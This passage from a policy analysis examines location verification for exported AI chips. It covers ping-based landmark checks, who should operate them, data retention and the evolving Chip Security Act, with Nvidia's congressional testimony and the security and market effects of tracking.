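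Remote use is even harder to detect. A researcher in Beijing can rent a chip in Johor and use it over the internet, and the chip will still respond just as quickly to a landmark server in Singapore.

Such rentals used to be generally lawful. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's legal status can therefore depend on the data centre's customers, even if the chip never moves.

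Suppose a data centre in Johor has 10,000 chips. Over a 30-day month they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If invoices show that Chinese companies bought 1.8 million of those hours, their share is 25%. Location checks could help confirm that the 10,000 chips are there, but the 1.8 million figure has to come from contracts, invoices and the logs that record which customer used which chips. A customer could also rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, so investigators would need to know who owned the subsidiary and who was using the account.

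Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium and call them relatively invasive, since auditors would need access to the companies' records. They give the same effectiveness rating to stricter checks before a sale, in which exporters search corporate filings for a customer's hidden owners. Those checks can stop a prohibited buyer from getting chips through an intermediary, but exporters can't use them to monitor the buyer afterwards. If a Chinese company bought the Johor data centre a year later, the chips there would still pass every location check, and BIS would need another way to learn about the new owner.

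## Who collects the data and under what rules

Whoever runs the landmark servers will learn roughly how many AI chips each data centre has, and will often be the first to know when some go missing. CSET suggests that BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could be responsible for tracking chips.

### Three possible operators

A chip designer such as Nvidia could start collecting location data soonest, because it puts the keys in its chips, writes their firmware and already runs Fleet Intelligence. But Nvidia would have to report its own customers. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and flagging a customer that size could reduce Nvidia's future sales. The flags could also become evidence that Nvidia had ignored a risk. Nvidia might still send BIS every flag, but BIS would have trouble noticing if it didn't.

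BIS has no sales to lose, and if it collected the data itself, it could immediately check each flag against its licence files. But foreign data centres may not want a US enforcement agency connecting to their servers. BIS would also be penalising people based on its own measurements, and defence lawyers would raise this.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that report the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. This operator would need little access to the chips, because the chip designer could give it a list of public keys while the private keys stayed in the chips. The designer would still have to supply the software that answers the signals.

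| | BIS | Chip designers | Certified third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | No sales to lose, but it would gather its own evidence | They would have to report paying customers | Low, if chip owners don't choose or pay it |
| Confidentiality | A US agency would hold foreign companies' data | They would learn about customers' resales and expansion | Less data in government hands, but a new target for hackers |
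| Cost | New servers and technical staff | Low at first, but each designer might build its own system | Certification and a contract, but all designers could share one system |
| Access to the chip | Needs the designer's software and public keys | Complete | Needs the designer's software and public keys |

The third party's independence would depend on its funding. If data centre owners could choose the operator, they might choose the one that flagged the fewest chips. A flat fee on every exported chip would avoid this. Spread across a million chips, the landmark network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year.

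BIS could keep the chip registry itself and give the operator only each chip's identifier and expected country. If a chip listed in Malaysia failed its checks, the operator would send the identifier to BIS, which would look up the owner. A hacker who broke into the operator's servers would get no list of owners, although the chips' network addresses would often reveal which data centre they were in.

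### Testing several methods first

CSET recommends that BIS at first let each responsible company use the form of location verification it prefers, so that the industry can develop and test several. After a testing period, BIS could require the best one or keep allowing a choice.

Letting companies choose their verification method seems sensible given how few published tests there are. An isolated data centre could use audits, while a well-connected one could answer pings. But a company with something to hide would pick the method it could fool most easily, so BIS would need to check the results itself. For each method, it could visit 59 randomly chosen sites that had passed. If it found nothing wrong at those sites, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the sites that passed under that method had passed wrongly.

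BIS should also announce in advance how long the trial will last and what error rate is acceptable. Otherwise, companies that dislike the eventual requirement could keep asking for more testing.

### Every reading or only flags

Suppose three landmarks each check a million chips once a week, pinging each chip 20 times. That makes 60 million timings a week, or about 3.1 billion a year. At 500 bytes each, a year of timings would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. BIS could easily store every reading, so the reason to send it less data is confidentiality.

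If BIS received only flags, it would get data on about 5% of the chips in the earlier example with a 3% false-alarm rate. But it couldn't interpret those flags very well without knowing how many chips each customer has, because 30 silent chips are normal out of 1,000 but alarming out of 30. BIS would also need to know whether other chips in the same building were still replying.

A reasonable compromise would be for the operator to send BIS three things:

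- the full readings for every flagged chip
- a weekly count of confirmed and unconfirmed chips for each shipment and site
- a random sample of readings from chips that passed

A random sample of the readings the operator marked as passes would help BIS catch an operator that was hiding flags or making mistakes. If 1% of the passes were wrong, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error, though BIS would need the registry or an inspection to recognise it. For chips outside the sample, BIS could request readings when it opened an investigation, and the operator could log each request so that an outside auditor could check for misuse.

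### How long to keep the data

Old readings matter even when they show nothing wrong. If a chip turns up in Shanghai in 2029, its last fast reply from Johor will help show when it left. Most cases can be brought for up to five years, so deleting all readings after one year would destroy useful evidence, including evidence that could clear an owner.

The operator doesn't need to keep all 60 timings from every weekly check. It could keep them for 90 days and then, for chips that had passed, delete all but the fastest signed reply from each check. This would reduce the older data by about 98%, and the remaining records would still show when a chip left to within about a week. For flagged chips, the operator should keep everything until the five years run out or any case ends.

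The registry is more sensitive than the timings because it would have the street address of each chip's data centre, while a ping might only place the chip within 100 km. A competitor who saw a cloud company's entry grow from 10,000 chips to 30,000 would learn about its expansion before its customers did. A foreign military might also be interested in the registry.

### Who else could see it

Other parts of the US government would have access besides BIS. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, would apply the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, which generally exempt information about export licensing and enforcement from public-records requests. But the Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest, congressional committees can ask for it, and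 agencies share evidence of violations with each other. Courts could also demand some of it.

Foreign governments may also want a say. Some countries require companies to store certain data locally or limit what they can send abroad. The June amendment would have the Commerce Department explain how its rules apply in such countries and provide flexibility where necessary. One option is to keep the full readings in the host country and send only flags to BIS. That would work in a friendly country with reliable courts but would be risky if local officials could warn a smuggler about an investigation.

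### What the Chip Security Act would require

The June amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It allows four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

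Here an attestation is a company's statement about its chips and doesn't involve a cryptographic signature. This option suits American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad. To accept an attestation from an American company or its subsidiary, Commerce would have to find that the company controlled its chips securely and continuously, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept attestations from other companies it considers reliable, but the amendment doesn't explicitly apply the same condition to them. Unless the final rule does, a well-connected foreign company might be able to vouch for its own chips without meeting that condition.

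Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, which would allow the kind of trial CSET recommends. The amendment lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but doesn't specify an operator. Commerce could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. In the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from that July, only companies with a licence or other export authorisation had to provide this information. The amendment's broader power would make a complete registry much more realistic, because server builders and resellers hold many of the records. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep the record, since it would help with current enforcement and might later help verify an international treaty.

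The amendment excludes chips in the United States, so smugglers could still avoid tracking by buying their chips there, as Hao Global did.

### How the text has changed

Members of the US Congress introduced the first version of the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered the amendment in June.

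| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reporting | Companies must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a check can't rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
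| Better mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change to the reporting duty matters most for enforcement. Under the 2025 text, a company whose licence application listed Johor would have had to report if it learned that its chips had moved to Jakarta or gone to the wrong user in the same building. The 2026 texts focus on "destinations of concern", meaning countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others Commerce adds. A fast reply from Jakarta would show that the chips weren't in China, so the company might not have to report anything.

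The 2026 duty would be stronger in one way. A company would have to report without waiting for credible information if a check failed to rule out diversion, including because a chip didn't respond, and the company had had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. But the June amendment changed "includes" to "may include", which lets Commerce leave this duty out of the final rule. If it did, a company could have a working location check and no specific duty under the Act to tell BIS when a check failed to rule out diversion. Restoring the March wording and adding back the wrong-location and wrong-user reports would give BIS much better leads.

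Under the June amendment, Commerce would send Congress its recommendations within 210 days of enactment, propose a rule within 270 days and finish it within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. Better mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, or longer if Commerce finished its assessment late. Rehman thinks the deadlines are too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them.

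At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers would move about 240,000 H100-equivalents into China during the extra six months or so. If the rule would have stopped a tenth of them, the later deadline would let through 24,000. But an untested rule could cause tens of thousands of false alarms, so some delay is reasonable. Commerce could use the year to require simple reports early and test the pings before relying on them.

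### How strong the kill-switch bar is

Under a clause in both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 amendment, nothing in the Act could "be construed to direct" Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The same applies to geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, and to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

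This clause stops Commerce from claiming that the Act forces it to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid kill switches, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Anyone worried about a future kill switch would want Congress to ban it explicitly.

In its June amendment, Congress removed a related provision of the 2025 text that listed "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips among the things Commerce should study. However, the clause protecting cybersecurity has become weaker. In 2025 the Act couldn't direct Commerce to require mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 wording is "meaningfully undermine".

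### Where the bill stands

Chip tracking has had support from both parties. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Super Micro indictment, made public the week before, had given the bill new urgency.

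Huizenga had already tried to attach the Act to the previous year's defence bill, with the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. In July 2026 a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill included the Act and two other chip bills. Senate Democrats blocked debate on that bill because of its price and the war in Iran, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212, with the war again the main objection (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and neither chamber's dispute was about chips.

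A new defence bill released by a senior House Republican on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that same week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) traces some of the bill's language to the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

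As of 9 December 2026, chip tracking was close to becoming a legal requirement. The House and Senate still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it, and negotiators may have changed details of the June amendment.

### Supporters and their critics

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants "confidence" that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*). Location checks could provide some of that confidence, but not if the Chinese military rented chips abroad.

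FDD Action, an advocacy group, argues in its endorsement *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would make export controls more effective by requiring technical measures against smuggling. Rocco makes a similar case in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a piece for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. But the June amendment wouldn't necessarily require such measures, because Commerce could accept predictable yearly audits everywhere.

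Companies that sell location checks would gain customers if the bill passed, so BIS should have someone else test their products, which may well work as claimed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, later gave a different account of Nvidia's view, telling MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

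Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, so Foster's account is one side's memory of private conversations. But it is supported by Nvidia's announcement of its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks after the interview.

That makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" was a better criticism in March, and it is still partly valid because nobody has published results from a test of many chips whose owners were trying to cheat. The association could reasonably ask Congress to require such a test before BIS penalises anyone over a failed check.

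### What Huang has told the public and Congress

In May 2025, days after BIS agents took away Hao Global's relabelled chips in New Jersey, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Prosecutors allege that Super Micro servers were also going to China at about that time. Huang may not have known about either case. He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack, but smugglers can use freight companies, and a Blackwell rack has since turned up in Shanghai.

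Huang had changed his position by the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, where he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Two days earlier, House members had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

Huang wrote in his testimony that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. Even if he is right, that would not show that Nvidia met its legal duties, because the export rules define knowledge more broadly than belief.

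Huang also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes could make Nvidia a better source of information, but it still has a conflict of interest because the new staff work for the company that sells the chips.

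The senators were suspicious of both Nvidia and the government. Scott asked whether companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about his reasons for selling to China and asked "why our government let him do that". Senators also raised his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. He denies ever giving her sensitive or confidential information. If Congress trusts neither Nvidia nor the officials who supervise it, an independent operator whose work both parties can audit looks like the best choice.

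### Whether tracking weakens security

China has objected to chip tracking on security grounds. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the following week that building in backdoors or kill switches would create dangerous vulnerabilities for hackers to exploit.

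The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the Chip Security Act couldn't have required one because it wasn't law. But Beijing has some reason to worry about future chips. The June amendment covers exports to every foreign country, so it could apply to H200s that Nvidia sells to China under licence.

A location check needs much less access than a kill switch. It shows which chip replied and how long the reply took, but reveals nothing about the customer's data or AI model. Someone who took over the landmark could falsify a location or collect network addresses, but couldn't use a properly designed check to switch off the chip.

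The software that answers the landmark is a security risk. If a million chips relied on the same program and it had a serious bug, a hacker might be able to get into servers all over the world. Opening firewalls to let the landmark's signals in would add to the risk. A safer design would have the chip's server contact the landmark first, so the owner wouldn't have to accept outside connections. The program should also run with as few permissions as possible, and outside experts should be able to inspect its code, as they can with Fleet Intelligence.

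Tracking chips would add some security risk, mostly from software bugs and leaked records. The risk seems manageable for a simple location check but much greater for anything that could change how a chip works. Audits would avoid the software risk, so military and other very sensitive sites might reasonably prefer them.

### Whether buyers would leave

In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three chip bills in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American critics worry that foreign buyers would choose chips without tracking, perhaps from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

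The H20 is weak evidence for this. Beijing restricted imports of the chip after raising concerns about the alleged backdoors, but it also had another reason to do so, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The restrictions also came from the government, while many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products.

Black-market prices suggest demand is strong. Buyers in China pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled servers, without a warranty and knowing that the supply could stop. A weekly signal and a fee of a few dollars would deter few buyers who want chips that badly. But lawful buyers elsewhere have more choice, and some may distrust an American system however cheap it is. Promising quicker licences would give them something in return for accepting it. The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms,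 but it doesn't guarantee that the rules will be loosened.

Nvidia's new requirement will provide a rough test of whether tracking reduces orders. Suppose orders from the cloud companies that must use Fleet Intelligence fall by 10%, while orders from similar customers that don't have to use it fall by 2%. Tracking might then explain the eight-point difference. But the new US licensing rules came into force in the same month as Nvidia's announcement and affect many of the same companies, so they could also explain the drop. Asking lost customers what they bought instead, and why, would help separate the two effects.

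The June amendment has a safeguard in case buyers do leave. Commerce would assess foreign competition every year and could waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and conflicted with national security, and if Commerce's other export powers couldn't deal with the competition. It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the 2025 draft. The longer notice would give Congress time to check whether customers were leaving or the industry just wanted to avoid being tracked.
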